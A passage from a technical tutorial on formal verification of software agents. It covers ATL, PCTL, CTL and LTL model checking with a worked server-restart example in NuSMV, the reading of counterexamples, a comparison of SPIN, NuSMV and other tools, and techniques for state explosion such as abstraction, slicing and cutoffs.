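The remedy is to require that an agent choose the same action in any two situations that look the same to it. Whether the agent can be sure of getting in then depends on its memory. An agent that remembers its failed attempts can try all 100 codes and is certain to get in, unless the lock limits attempts. An agent without memory sees the same situation after each failure, so it keeps typing the same code.

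Memory makes an agent more capable but can make model checking undecidable. When agents have imperfect information and remember everything they have observed, no algorithm can decide every ATL formula on every finite model. The difficulty arises when members of a group have observed different things and must coordinate over histories of unlimited length without being able to share their observations.

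Without memory the problem is decidable, because there are finitely many strategies to try. An agent with three actions in each of ten distinguishable situations has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 strategies, and the number of strategies for a group is the product of its members' numbers. The problem is decidable even for agents with memory if every agent can see every action, as Francesco Belardinelli and colleagues showed in one of the four works on strategies in the 2018 review.

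### How likely a failure is

Sometimes the owner can accept a failure if it is rare. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) replaces A and E with an operator P that has a numerical bound. For a requirement ψ about single runs, P≤0.05[ψ] is true in a state if the probability that a run from that state satisfies ψ is at most 5%. The simplest suitable model is a Markov chain, a graph in which each transition has a probability and the probabilities leaving each state add up to 1.

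Suppose that in each minute of waiting, an approval arrives with probability 0.3, the timeout expires with probability 0.1 and nothing happens with probability 0.6. The owner requires that at most 5% of requests lead to an unapproved restart:

P≤0.05[¬*done* U (*restart* ∧ ¬*approved*)]

Let *x* be the probability of an unapproved restart from s₁. If the timeout expires, the failure has occurred. If an approval arrives, the job will finish properly. If nothing happens, the agent is back in s₁ and the probability is *x* again. Therefore:

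*x* = 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.6 × *x*

This gives *x* = 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, so the requirement fails by a wide margin. A model checker sets up one such equation for each state and solves them together.

If the formula used F(*restart* ∧ ¬*approved*) instead of "until", the probability would be 1, because the agent returns to watching after each job, the server in this model fails again, and some request eventually times out.

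A real timer expires after a fixed wait, not at random. If approvals arrive with probability 0.3 per minute and the timer is set to *n* minutes, the probability of an unapproved restart is 0.7ⁿ, which falls below 5% at nine minutes. To represent a nine-minute timer, the engineer would replace s₁ with nine waiting states, one for each minute.

Probabilities also remove the false alarm for R2, which came from the run that waits forever. In the Markov chain the probability of waiting for *n* minutes is 0.6ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, so P≥1[F *done*] is true at s₁.

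PRISM, developed since 1999 mainly at the universities of Birmingham and Oxford, is a widely used model checker for PCTL and related logics. Dennis and colleagues extended AJPF so that it can run a BDI program, build the graph of its states and export the graph to PRISM. They wanted to account for the reliability of sensors and the chance that an action has its intended effect, both of which LTL ignores. Exporting also saves time when there are several requirements, because AJPF builds the graph, which is the slow step, only once. But AJPF must then explore the whole graph, whereas it can sometimes stop early when checking a single requirement. Anyone seeking certification would also have to justify trust in two tools.

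Someone still has to supply the probabilities. The 25% depends entirely on the 0.3 and 0.1, and using the same probabilities for every minute of the day is wrong if the staff go home at six o'clock. An engineer can estimate the probabilities from recorded runs, as ProbGuard does for LLM agents, or repeat the calculation with a range of values to see whether the verdict changes.

### Whether the operators describe the agent or its modeller

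An agent's program contains facts, goals and plans, but no possible worlds. Critics of BDI logics object that nobody has explained how to obtain the accessible worlds from a program. An engineer who invents these worlds may check a requirement about beliefs that the agent never has. Rao and Georgeff (1995) reported that people who build BDI systems doubted the relevance of the logics, and responded with a simplified interpreter for practical use.

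For BDI programs, the definitions used by Bordini and colleagues and by AJPF largely resolve the objection, because the model checker reads beliefs and goals directly from the program's data. The names are still a choice. Somebody decided that a suspended plan still counts as an intention, and the designers of another tool could decide otherwise. But anyone can look up the definition and see which data a result refers to.

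Defenders of the logics can also reply that a designer may describe an agent in terms the agent doesn't use. Singh, Rao and Georgeff, in *Formal Methods in DAI*, a chapter on distributed artificial intelligence, distinguish a logic in which an agent reasons from a logic in which a designer reasons about the agent. The agent's logic has to be fast enough to use while events are happening, whereas the designer's can be richer and slower. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal theories of knowledge in AI and robotics*, argued for this outside view of knowledge, in which a machine can know something without storing it as a sentence, provided that its internal state is suitably related to the state of its surroundings.

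This is a good defence of the K operator, which was never meant to describe an entry in memory, but it is weaker for intentions. An engineer can investigate whether A's reply guarantees an approval without reading A's code, because that is a fact about the messaging system. No comparable fact outside the program determines which futures A has committed itself to, so a possible-worlds model of intentions needs some link to the program before we can learn much from a result about it.

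The two ways of defining the operators can also be combined. AJPF can establish that the program restarts the server only when its belief base contains an approval, and MCMAS can then establish whether such an entry guarantees that somebody gave that approval. If k₃ is reachable, the program may pass its check in AJPF and still restart the server without approval.

If the ATL formula ⟨⟨*agent*⟩⟩F *done* holds, the agent has a successful strategy, but its program may not follow it. The finished program's rules fix what the agent will do in each situation, so plain CTL is enough to check the consequences. The coalition operator is then more useful for checking what the people around the agent can do, such as whether the staff can prevent a restart or whether an outsider can force one.

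## Running the check and reading a counterexample

Once the engineer has a model and a requirement, the check is automatic. For CTL, the method is simple enough to carry out by hand on the restart agent. Doing so shows where a counterexample comes from and why two of the agent's three requirements fail.

### The labelling algorithm

*Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, 1986) gives the standard method. It breaks the formula into subformulas and labels each state with the ones that are true there. It starts with the basic facts and works up to the whole formula, so it handles each subformula after the smaller ones it contains. The requirement holds if s₀ is labelled with the whole formula.

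Only EX, EU and EG need their own procedures, because the other pairs of operators can be written in terms of them. For example, AF *f* is equivalent to ¬EG ¬*f*, since *f* is inevitable exactly when no path avoids it forever. The pseudocode below simplifies a version from Mitra's course slides, *Lecture 3*.

```
CHECK(f):
    for each part g of f, from the smallest up to f itself:
        g is a basic fact:  label the states where the model lists it
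        g is ¬a:            label every state that lacks the label a
        g is a ∧ b:         label every state that has both labels
        g is EX a:          label every state with a successor labelled a
        g is E[a U b]:      LABEL_EU(a, b)
        g is EG a:          LABEL_EG(a)
    answer "yes" if s₀ has the label f, otherwise "no"
```

LABEL_EU(a, b):
    T := all states labelled b
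    repeat
        add to T every state labelled a that has a successor in T
    until T stops growing
    label every state in T with E[a U b]

LABEL_EG(a):
    T := all states labelled a
    repeat
        remove from T every state that has no successor in T
    until T stops shrinking
    label every state in T with EG a
```

The EU set can only grow and the EG set can only shrink, so both loops must end on a finite model. A state stays in the EG set only if an infinite path starts at that state and never leaves the set.

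As written, each round rechecks the whole model. Mitra's procedures avoid this. For EU, the program keeps a list of newly labelled states and checks only their predecessors, so it crosses each transition once. For EG, it deletes the states where *a* is false and searches the rest for strongly connected components, which are sets of states that can all reach one another. A component with at least one transition contains a loop where a run can stay forever, so the program labels those components and works backwards from them.

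Each part of the formula then takes time proportional to the number of states plus the number of transitions, |S| + |R|. The whole check takes time proportional to |*f*| × (|S| + |R|), where |*f*| is the number of facts and operators in the formula. The restart model has 6 states and 8 transitions, and R1, written as ¬E[true U (*restart* ∧ ¬*approved*)], has seven facts and operators, so the bound is a small multiple of 7 × 14 = 98 steps. In 1986, Clarke and colleagues considered the method practical for up to a few thousand states.

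### Checking the restart agent

This is the restart model in the input language of NuSMV, with its three requirements:

```
MODULE main
VAR state : {s0, s1, s2, s3, s4, s5};
ASSIGN
  init(state) := s0;
  next(state) := case
    state = s0 : s1;
    state = s1 : {s1, s2, s5};
    state = s2 : s3;
    state = s3 : s4;
    state = s4 : s0;
    state = s5 : s4;
  esac;
DEFINE
  idle     := (state = s0);
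  waiting  := (state = s1);
  approved := (state in {s2, s3});
  restart  := (state in {s3, s5});
  done     := (state = s4);
CTLSPEC AG (restart -> approved)
CTLSPEC AG (waiting -> AF done)
CTLSPEC AG EF idle
```

The next table shows the sets that the algorithm computes in each round. A plus sign marks states added to a set, and a minus sign marks states removed from it.

| Set | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
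|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: EF(*restart* ∧ ¬*approved*) | s₅ | + s₁ | + s₀ | + s₄ | + s₃ | + s₂ |
| R2: EG ¬*done* | s₀, s₁, s₂, s₃, s₅ | − s₃, s₅ | − s₂ | | | |
| R2: EF(*waiting* ∧ EG ¬*done*) | s₁ | + s₀ | + s₄ | + s₃, s₅ | + s₂ | |
| R3: EF *idle* | s₀ | + s₄ | + s₃, s₅ | + s₁, s₂ | | |

R1 requires that no path lead to a restart without approval. Only s₅ is such a restart, so the check starts there and repeatedly adds predecessors to build the set of states that can reach it. It first adds s₁, the only predecessor of s₅, and then s₀, the only predecessor of s₁ not already in the set. The set keeps growing until it contains all six states. Even s₂ and s₃, where the agent has approval, are included because the agent goes back to watching afterwards and may restart without approval next time.

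Since s₀ is in the set, R1 fails. The rounds also give the counterexample. The check added s₀ because it leads to s₁, and added s₁ because it leads to s₅, so the path is s₀, s₁, s₅. On this path, the server stops responding, the agent asks for permission, the timeout expires and the agent restarts the server. No shorter counterexample exists, because the check adds each state in the earliest possible round.

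Checking R2 takes two stages. The algorithm first looks for states from which a run can avoid *done* forever. It starts with every state except s₄. It removes s₃ and s₅ because they lead only to s₄, and then s₂ because it leads only to s₃. State s₁ stays because of its loop, and s₀ stays because it leads to s₁. So AF *done* is true in s₂, s₃, s₄ and s₅ but not in s₀ or s₁.

The second stage checks whether the agent can reach a state where it is waiting and can avoid finishing. It can reach s₁, which is such a state, so R2 fails. The counterexample is the path s₀, s₁, s₁, and so on, in which the agent waits forever.

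For R3, the set of states that can return to *idle* grows to include all six. No state violates EF *idle*, so no path can reach a violation, and R3 holds.

### Repairing the agent

The obvious repair for R1 is to remove the timeout, which deletes the transition from s₁ to s₅. In the new check, the set for R1 starts as {s₅} and never grows because no transition leads to s₅ any more, so R1 holds. The agent can still reach an approved restart through s₁, s₂ and s₃, so the pass isn't vacuous. R3 still holds.

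R2 fails with the same counterexample as before, in which the agent waits forever. This was a false alarm for the original agent, but the repaired agent has no timer to end the wait. It will wait forever if a member of staff never answers, which can certainly happen.

An engineer can make R2 pass by adding a fairness constraint. In the version that Clarke and colleagues introduced, this is a condition that must be true infinitely often along a run. A run that meets every constraint is fair. The model checker then reads A as "on every fair run" and E as "on some fair run". In NuSMV, the engineer adds one line, `FAIRNESS !waiting`, which excludes any run in which `waiting` eventually stays true forever.

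To find the states from which a fair run can avoid *done*, the algorithm deletes s₄ and looks for strongly connected components as before, but keeps only those that contain, for each constraint, at least one state that satisfies it. The only loop left is at s₁, and the agent is waiting throughout it, so the algorithm discards it. No fair run avoids *done*, so R2 holds. The running time grows in proportion to the number of constraints.

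In the repaired model, approval is the only way out of s₁, so the constraint amounts to assuming that the staff eventually approve every request. That is most of what R2 was meant to guarantee. The assumption may not be justified, because people go on holiday, miss messages and sometimes don't reply when they mean "no".

A similar constraint can be reasonable in other settings. Clarke and colleagues checked the alternating bit protocol, a way of sending messages over a channel that may lose or garble them. Their model had 251 states. The requirement that messages arrive in order and unaltered failed at first because the channel could spoil every retransmission. It held once they considered only runs that return to the starting state infinitely often. An occasionally noisy channel plausibly behaves that way, though a cut cable doesn't. The constraint largely assumes that messages keep getting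 through, so the check is more informative about their order and content than about whether they arrive.

A better repair, suggested earlier, is for the restart agent to hand the problem to a second member of staff when the timeout expires. In the model, s₅ loses the label *restart* and still leads to s₄. R1 now holds because no state has a restart without approval. R2 still needs the constraint that waiting ends, but a timer ensures this, and an engineer can test the timer. However, *done* now means only that the agent has finished its part, so the server may still be down.

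Fairness constraints can also make a formula pass vacuously. If an engineer writes a constraint that no run can meet, such as `FAIRNESS waiting & done`, there are no fair paths, and every requirement that starts with `A` is true. Checking `EG true` exposes the mistake, because under fairness it is true only in states where a fair path begins.

### The automaton method for LTL

Labelling states doesn't work for LTL, because an LTL formula is true or false of a whole run and a state can lie on many runs. LTL model checkers instead search for a run that satisfies the negation of the requirement. For R2, written G(*waiting* ⇒ F *done*), the method goes as follows.

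1. Negate the formula. The result is F(*waiting* ∧ G ¬*done*), which means that at some point the agent is waiting and the job never gets done.
2. Build an automaton that accepts exactly the runs with this property. Two states are enough. In q₀ the automaton can read any state of the model. When it reads a waiting state, it may stay in q₀ or guess that this wait will never lead to a finished job and move to q₁. In q₁ it can read only states where *done* is false. It accepts an infinite run if some sequence of guesses visits q₁ infinitely often.
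3. Combine the automaton with the model, so that they move together. The combination, called the product, has at most 6 × 2 = 12 states, each a pair such as (s₁, q₀).
4. Search the product for a cycle that the agent can reach and that passes through q₁.

In the original restart model, the search goes from (s₀, q₀) to (s₁, q₀) and then to (s₁, q₁), which can repeat forever. This is an accepting cycle, and removing the automaton's half of each pair gives the counterexample s₀, s₁, s₁, and so on. If the agent reaches s₄ after a wrong guess, the automaton has no legal move and that attempt ends. If there is no accepting cycle, no run satisfies the negation, so the requirement holds.

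SPIN's term for the automaton is "never claim". SPIN alternates one step of the claim with one step of the model, as Radziwiłowicz (2026) describes in *Applications and Limitations of the SPIN model checker*. According to Mirea (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of Specification Types in NuSMV*, NuSMV instead adds the automaton's variables to the model and runs an equivalent CTL check on the enlarged model.

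The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula. For a model of size *n* and a formula of length *m*, LTL model checking takes time *n* × 2^O(*m*), compared with *n* × *m* for CTL. LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete, so there is almost certainly no algorithm that is fast for every formula. Clarke and colleagues proved that CTL* model checking is also PSPACE-complete, and gave this as a reason for using only CTL.

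In practice, checking time depends on the length of the formulas. *Approximate LTL model checking* (2018) reports that nuXmv, the successor to NuSMV, took 0.017 seconds on average for formulas of length 25 and 258.7 seconds for length 500. Formulas 20 times as long therefore took about 15,000 times as long to check. But R2 has only five symbols in LTL, and few engineers would write a single requirement with 500.

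For short formulas the difference is modest, and LTL is sometimes faster. Mirea, in an undergraduate thesis, wrote the same requirements in both logics for three hardware-style models and timed NuSMV 2.7.1 on them. CTL was usually faster. For a bus shared by ten devices, checking that a request eventually succeeds took 24 seconds in CTL and 120 in LTL. But for 18 processing pipelines, a requirement with one AF nested inside another took 14 seconds in CTL and 3.6 in LTL, although CTL had been faster with 10 and 15 pipelines. Three small models can't establish a rule, but they suggest that speed is a poor reason to choose CTL for an agent. A better reason is the need for requirements like R3.

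### Real fault or false alarm

A counterexample proves that the model violates the formula. To find out what it means for the agent, the engineer replays it against the real program and its environment, checking at each step whether the same thing could happen there.

| What the replay shows | Example | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Every step can happen, and the outcome is unacceptable | The restart agent goes through s₀, s₁, s₅ | The agent |
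| The run can't happen in reality | The agent waits forever despite a working timer | The assumptions, once somebody has confirmed them |
| A step comes from a slip in writing the model | An approval appears although nobody sent one | The model |
| Every step can happen, and the outcome is acceptable | The rubbish-collecting robot briefly holds an outdated belief | The requirement |

When a counterexample ends in a cycle, the reader has to check whether the cycle can repeat forever, as well as whether each step is possible. Each step of the loop at s₁ is possible, since the agent may well wait another second, but a working timer would keep the loop from repeating forever.

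Some modelling mistakes come from differences between tools. *Ten Diverse Formal Models for a CBTC Automatic Train Supervision System* (Mazzanti and Ferrari, 2018) models the same metro scheduling problem in ten frameworks. In SPIN, a variable that a step doesn't mention keeps its old value. In NuSMV, it may take any value of its type, and so may a variable with no stated initial value. An engineer who moves a model from SPIN to NuSMV and forgets to state that a variable keeps its value may therefore see a counterexample in which that variable changes for no reason.

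NuSMV also requires every state to have a successor. A train can't move when the next stretch of track is occupied, so Mazzanti and Ferrari had to add steps in which nothing changes. These steps create runs where the trains stand still forever, and the AF formula "all trains inevitably arrive" can fail on such a run. The cycle looks like the one at s₁, but it comes from NuSMV's rule, not from the railway. Mazzanti and Ferrari suggest adding a fairness constraint or avoiding such formulas.

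False alarms can be useful because each one points to an assumption that nobody had written down. Dinh and Holvoet based a procedure on this in *Verifying autonomous decision making against environment assumptions*. They checked the program that decides what a drone does while it inspects an electricity pylon, starting with no assumptions about the drone's surroundings. Each time the model checker found a counterexample, they added the assumption that ruled it out, until the requirement held.

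Some of the resulting assumptions are close to definitions, such as that the drone changes its location only while flying. Others are strong, such as the assumption that the communication link never fails completely, which is used to show that the drone always notifies its operator of conditions such as a low battery. This assumption is necessary because no drone could send a message without a link, but it means the result doesn't cover a complete loss of communication, when an operator would worry most. Another strong assumption is that the operator eventually gives permission to start. It resembles the assumption about the staff in the repaired restart agent, but it is easier to accept because a drone that waits on the ground forever does no harm.

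With this procedure, an engineer can make almost any requirement pass by adding enough assumptions, so each assumption needs a justification beyond the fact that it removed a counterexample. When the false alarm comes from detail that the engineer left out of the model, the better remedy is to put some of it back. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues automated this step in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000).

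### Counterexamples that need more than one path

Every failed LTL formula has a single run as its counterexample, but a failed CTL formula may need more. After the first repair, for example, EF(*restart* ∧ ¬*approved*) is false, and no single path can show this. The evidence is the whole reachable part of the model, states s₀ to s₄, with all its transitions.

*Visualising CTL Witnesses and Counterexamples* (Rensink, 2026) defines evidence for a verdict as a part of the model that guarantees the verdict, whatever the rest of the model looks like. One successor where *f* holds is enough to show that EX *f* is true, but evidence that it is false must include every successor. The same definition covers passes and failures because a CTL formula fails exactly when its negation holds. In LTL, a formula and its negation can both fail. In the original restart model, for example, neither F *done*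 nor ¬F *done* holds, because some runs finish the job and others don't.

Counterexamples are hardest to read when the formula mixes the two kinds of evidence. For example, AF AG *up* is false for the server that is waiting for one final upgrade. A model checker that returns a single path would give t₀, t₀, t₀, and so on, a run on which the server never goes down. This path doesn't show the side branch from t₀ to t₁, which explains why the formula is false.

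*Tree-like Counterexamples in Model Checking* (Clarke, Jha and colleagues, 2002) established that counterexamples to formulas that use only A generally take the form of a tree. Counterexamples to requirements about knowledge need side branches too. *Rich Counter-Examples for Temporal-Epistemic Logic Model Checking* (Busard and Pecheur, 2012) gives the example of Alice, who picks a number between 10 and 100, and Bob, who must find out whether it is prime by asking whether it is divisible by numbers of his choice. The requirement that Bob eventually knows the answer fails if he gets only three questions. Suppose the number is 19 and he asks about 2, 3 and 5. A standard model checker returns the run with its three answers of "no", which doesn't explain why Bob still doesn't know. The explanation also needs a number that isn't prime and would have given the same answers, such as 49.

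Busard and Pecheur extended NuSMV to produce these branching counterexamples and to label each state with the part of the formula it explains. In the worst case, the tree grows exponentially with the length of the formula, so they also wrote a program for browsing it. An engineer whose tool returns only one path can get some of the same information by checking the inner part of the formula at each state on that path.

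### Choosing SPIN, NuSMV or nuXmv

The requirements sometimes determine which model checker to use. SPIN checks LTL but not CTL, so R3, a CTL requirement, needs NuSMV or nuXmv, which accept both. When more than one tool would work, published timings help somewhat, although the two most relevant comparisons seem to disagree.

Mazzanti and Ferrari's metro model has eight trains and 1,636,535 states. They checked that all the trains complete their journeys, and they report times as ranges because the time depended on how they wrote the model and set up each tool. Dinh and Holvoet's drone chooses among 17 actions based on 16 variables, whose values can combine in 221,184 ways. They checked four requirements with all the necessary assumptions and stopped each check after 20 minutes.

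| Tool | Metro | Drone, per requirement |
|---|---|---|
| NuSMV (or nuXmv, for the metro) | 2.9–43 seconds | 0.02–0.6 seconds |
| SPIN | 13–47 seconds | No result |
| TLC, for the language TLA+ | 3 minutes | No result |
| ProB | 32 minutes | No result |
| UPPAAL | 16 seconds | Not tested |
| Alloy | Not tested | 1–4 seconds, for runs of up to 50 steps |

SPIN handled the metro easily but failed on the drone, which has far fewer combinations. Dinh and Holvoet explain that SPIN, TLC and ProB store states one at a time, while NuSMV represents large sets of states as formulas. The number of transitions probably matters too. At most eight trains can move next, so each metro state has at most eight successors. The drone's surroundings are unrestricted, so before any assumptions apply, each of the 221,184 combinations can follow any other, which gives about 49 billion transitions.

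If this is right, it matters particularly for agents, because researchers often leave an agent's surroundings unrestricted on purpose. Dinh and Holvoet mention one other supporting case, in which researchers first checked a domestic care robot with SPIN, then switched to NuSMV and could verify more requirements in less time. However, the researchers had carefully written the NuSMV model by hand, so the improvement may not be due to the tool alone.

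*SCTL* (2016) compared NuSMV and nuXmv with three other CTL checkers and found that both slowed down mainly as the number of variables grew. They did best on formulas such as AG, where a checker has to visit nearly every state. On most other formulas, the other three tools searched fewer states and handled larger models better. One of those three, SCTLProV, was the paper's own tool, and it performed best in most cases.

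SPIN is the natural choice for several programs that run at once and exchange messages. Its modeling language, Promela, looks like ordinary program code, and a companion tool can extract models from programs written in C. SPIN can also search fewer states when the order of two independent steps makes no difference. In Radziwiłowicz's test on six processes competing for a lock, this reduced the search from 6.0 million to 3.2 million states and the time from 3.1 to 1.0 seconds. TLC took about 12 seconds on its own version of the model, or 2 seconds when it treated interchangeable processes as identical.

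NuSMV is therefore the better starting point for a single agent with unrestricted percepts, or for any requirement that something must remain possible. SPIN suits a team of agents whose main risk is the timing of their messages. Switching to nuXmv is worthwhile when the model contains numbers without a fixed limit, which NuSMV can't represent.

If a mistake would be serious, the engineer can check the model with two tools. Mazzanti and Ferrari point out that none of the ten frameworks they used has the highest level of certification that safety standards usually demand, so agreement between independent tools increases confidence in a result. Comparing the number of reachable states is a quick first test. If the counts differ between versions that should be equivalent, at least one version probably contains a mistake.

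## When the model has too many states

A model checker can check the restart agent's six states in an instant. But a company might run a copy of the agent on each of its ten servers. If the copies work independently, any combination of their states can occur, so the joint model has 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 states. If one agent moves at a time, the model has 10 × 8 × 6⁹ = 806,215,680 transitions. Each additional agent multiplies the number of states by six. Researchers call this growth "state explosion".

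A tool that uses 100 bytes to store each state would need about 6 gigabytes for ten agents, which a laptop can hold, but 218 gigabytes for twelve, which is too much. Adding facts to a single agent also multiplies the number of states, since 30 independent yes-or-no facts give over a billion combinations.

The model checker either runs out of memory or continues for hours with no sign of when it will finish. Either way, the engineer doesn't learn whether the requirement holds. *Automatic Model Generation and Scalable Verification for Autonomous Vehicles* (Gu, 2020) uses UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with clocks, to plan the work of driverless trucks and a wheel loader in a quarry. UPPAAL checks whether the vehicles can move all the stone within a time limit, and the run it returns serves as the plan. With four vehicles, the search covered 2,058,132 states and took 5.6 hours. With five,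 it ran out of memory. A related tool, UPPAAL STRATEGO, looks for a plan that works however long each task takes. It handled two vehicles but ran out of memory with three.

### Searching the same model more cheaply

Some remedies reduce the work without changing the verdict. One is to store a set of states as a formula instead of listing its members. Suppose the tool numbers each restart agent's states from 0 to 5 and writes the number as three bits. The codes 110 and 111 are unused, so the formula "no agent has 1 for both of its first two bits" describes the set of all 60 million joint states.

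A binary decision diagram represents such a formula as a flowchart that tests the bits in a fixed order and stores identical parts only once. Here it tests an agent's first bit. If the bit is 0, it moves on to the next agent. If it is 1, it tests the second bit and rejects the state if that is also 1. The diagram therefore needs two tests per agent, or 20 for all ten. The labelling algorithm's steps, such as adding all the predecessors of a set, become operations on whole diagrams, as in NuSMV.

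The drawback of decision diagrams is that their size is hard to predict and can range from tiny to enormous. For example, a diagram might represent the set of states in which agent 1 matches agent 6, agent 2 matches agent 7, and so on up to agents 5 and 10, where each agent has six possible states. If the diagram tests the agents in numerical order, it must keep track of all 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations of the first five before it can compare any pair. If it tests agent 1, then 6, then 2, then 7, and so on, it stays small. Finding a good order is hard, and for some sets no order keeps the diagram small.

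Partial-order reduction avoids exploring every order of the same independent steps. If ten agents each take one such step, they can do so in 3,628,800 orders, which between them pass through 1,024 different states and all end in the same one. The tool follows just one order, which passes through 11 states. This is safe only if the steps don't affect one another and the requirement gives the same result for every order, which generally rules out the "next" operator. The reduction is smaller when agents share something, which is why SPIN's search of six processes competing for a lock shrank only by about half. CTL requirements impose stricter conditions, because the smaller model must preserve the choices available at each state.

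Symmetry reduction works on identical agents. The tool records only how many agents are in each state, not which ones. For ten agents with six states each, this reduces about 60 million combined states to 3,003. The tool can then no longer tell the agents apart, but if a requirement mentions agent 3, the engineer can keep that agent separate and merge the other nine, which gives 12,012 states. The method stops working if the agents differ in a way that affects their behaviour, for instance if lower-numbered agents have priority.

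### Looking for short violations

Bounded model checking looks only for violations within a fixed number of steps, *k*. The tool writes a formula that describes a run of that length with a bad state somewhere in it:

start(x₀) ∧ step(x₀, x₁) ∧ … ∧ step(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ (bad(x₀) ∨ … ∨ bad(xₖ))

The model checker passes this formula to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of true or false to the variables makes a formula true. For R1, the rule against unapproved restarts, "bad" means *restart* ∧ ¬*approved*. The solver finds no solution for *k* = 0 or *k* = 1. For *k* = 2 it finds s₀, s₁, s₅, the run in which the timeout expires. Two steps are also enough with ten agents, because only one of them has to break R1. The formula then describes three joint states of 30 bits each, which is far smaller than a list of 60 million states.

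If the solver finds no violation, the result covers only the first *k* steps. It is a full proof of a safety property if every reachable state can be reached within *k* steps. In the restart agent without the timeout, the farthest state is s₄, four steps from the start, so ten independent agents need 40 steps. In a large model, this number is often unknown or too big to use. The method suits requirements that a single run can refute, which excludes R3, the requirement that the agent can always return to watching.

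### Merging states and the false alarms this causes

Abstraction makes the model smaller. Suppose the server's owner wants the restart agent never to restart anything before asking for permission, written A[¬*restart* W *waiting*]. The original agent, with its timeout, meets this requirement because it always asks first, even if it doesn't always wait for an answer. The formula contains only *restart* and *waiting*, so the engineer merges the states that agree on those two facts. One merged state can step to another if any state in the first can step to any state in the second.

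| Merged state | Members | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| a | s₀, s₂, s₄ | a, b, c |
| b (*waiting*) | s₁ | a, b, c |
| c (*restart*) | s₃, s₅ | a |

The requirement fails in this model. The counterexample is the path from a to c, in which the agent restarts with no request before it. Replaying the path on the original model shows that it is a false alarm, because the agent starts in s₀ and can go only to s₁. The step from a to c comes from the approved state s₂, which is also in a.

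To remove the false alarm, the engineer separates the state where the replay got stuck from the state that supplied the step:

| Merged state | Members | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| a | s₀, s₄ | a, b |
| b (*waiting*) | s₁ | b, c, d |
| c (*restart*) | s₃, s₅ | a |
| d | s₂ | c |

Every path from a to c now goes through b, so the requirement holds. Reducing the model from six states to four means that ten copies have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 joint states, 58 times fewer than before. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement automatically repeats this cycle of checking, replaying and splitting.

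The merged model, like a model with unrestricted surroundings, allows every run of the original agent and some invented ones. If a requirement about all runs holds in the merged model, it also holds for the original agent, but no other result carries over. One invented run stays in state a forever, because the step from s₄ to s₀ has become a loop. Checking that the agent eventually asks for permission would therefore produce another false alarm. In the worst case, refinement continues until every state is separate again and the model is as large as the original.

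### Remedies designed for agents

A BDI program consists of separate plans, so a tool can look for plans that can't affect the requirement and delete them before the check. In 2004, Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, in *State-Space Reduction Techniques in Agent Verification*, adapted this technique, called slicing, to AgentSpeak. Their algorithm has three stages:

1. Draw a graph of what can influence what. For example, a plan that adds a belief influences every plan whose conditions mention that belief, and an action influences the percepts that it can change.
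2. For each belief, goal or action in the requirement, mark every plan from which the graph leads to it.
3. Delete the unmarked plans. If an agent has no plans left, delete the agent.

If the restart agent also had plans for writing a weekly report, and nothing in the report affected its restarts, a check of R1 could leave out those plans. *Property-based slicing for agent verification* (Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, 2009) developed the method further. Winikoff, Dennis and Fisher report in *Slicing Agent Programs for more Efficient Verification* that the method cut the time to check one property by 61%.

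A 61% cut makes a check about 2.6 times as fast. This helps with a tool as slow as AJPF, but it doesn't make up for adding even one more restart agent, which multiplies the number of states by six. The saving also depends on the requirement, and slicing removes nothing if everything in the program affects it.

Winikoff and colleagues found that the older algorithm kept more than it needed to. It ignored the order of steps within a plan, and it kept plans for goals that the agent could never adopt from its starting goals. Their version follows the language's execution rules more closely, deletes unreachable plans and removes irrelevant steps from the rest. They describe the gain from removing parts of plans as substantial. They left a formal proof of the method for future work. The proof matters because a slicer that wrongly deletes a relevant plan could turn a failed check into a pass.

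For the quarry, Gu combined model checking with machine learning. UPPAAL first runs many random simulations. Runs in which the vehicles finish their work earn a reward, which is larger the sooner they finish, and runs that end in deadlock earn a penalty. A learning algorithm uses these scores to build a table of the value of each action in each situation. The engineer adds the table to the model so that each vehicle takes the action with the highest value. This leaves a much smaller model, which UPPAAL checks exhaustively. The check can establish, for example, that two vehicles never occupy the same loading point, or that a vehicle with a low battery reaches the charger in time.

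With four vehicles, the whole procedure took about 3 minutes, compared with over 5 hours for the search without learning. With three vehicles, the search without learning was faster, although it solved an easier problem in which every task takes a fixed time. The procedure also worked for six vehicles, the most that Gu tried, and the time grew almost linearly with their number. Results for two to six vehicles are weak evidence of what would happen with 50.

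The final check covers only vehicles that follow the learned table. That is enough if the real vehicles will use that table, but it gives no assurance about other plans. Gu (2022), in *Formal Methods for Scalable Synthesis and Verification of Autonomous Systems*, describes the method as sound but not complete, so a plan that passes the check is correct, but learning can miss a plan that exists.

### Any number of agents

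Checking a system with ten agents doesn't show that it would be safe with eleven, and nobody can check every number one at a time. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that no algorithm can tell, for every system of finite-state components, whether it stays safe however many components it has. Each agent can store one cell of a computer's memory, so an unlimited supply of simple agents can simulate any program. Asking whether some number of them ever reaches a certain state then amounts to asking whether the program ever halts, which no algorithm can answer for every program.

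Many particular systems are easier to check. Suppose any number of restart agents share a lock, which an agent must hold during a restart and which only its holder can release. Two agents must never restart at the same time. If a large team could violate this requirement, some run would end with two agents restarting together. If every other agent's steps were deleted from that run, the two could still take all of their own steps, because neither ever needs a third agent to do anything. So if any team can violate the requirement, a team of two can. Two is therefore called the cutoff, because checking a team of two is enough to verify every larger team.

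The argument depends on how the agents interact. If the lock failed only when three requests arrived together, a check of two agents would miss the fault.

In *Parameterised verification for multi-agent systems* (2016), Panagiotis Kouvaros and Alessio Lomuscio present procedures for finding cutoffs automatically. They describe a system by a template for each role and one for the environment, with any number of agents in each role. They distinguish three classes of system by how the agents interact with one another and with the environment. The procedures test whether one template can imitate the relevant behaviour of another. Any cutoff they find is correct. For one class the procedure is also complete, which makes the verification problem decidable, but for the others it may find no cutoff.

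In this method, requirements can use "on all paths" and the knowledge operator K, but not "next", because adding an agent can insert extra steps between any two events. Agents in the same role must also be identical. The method therefore suits swarms of simple robots better than teams in which each agent has its own program.

### Agents controlled by small neural networks

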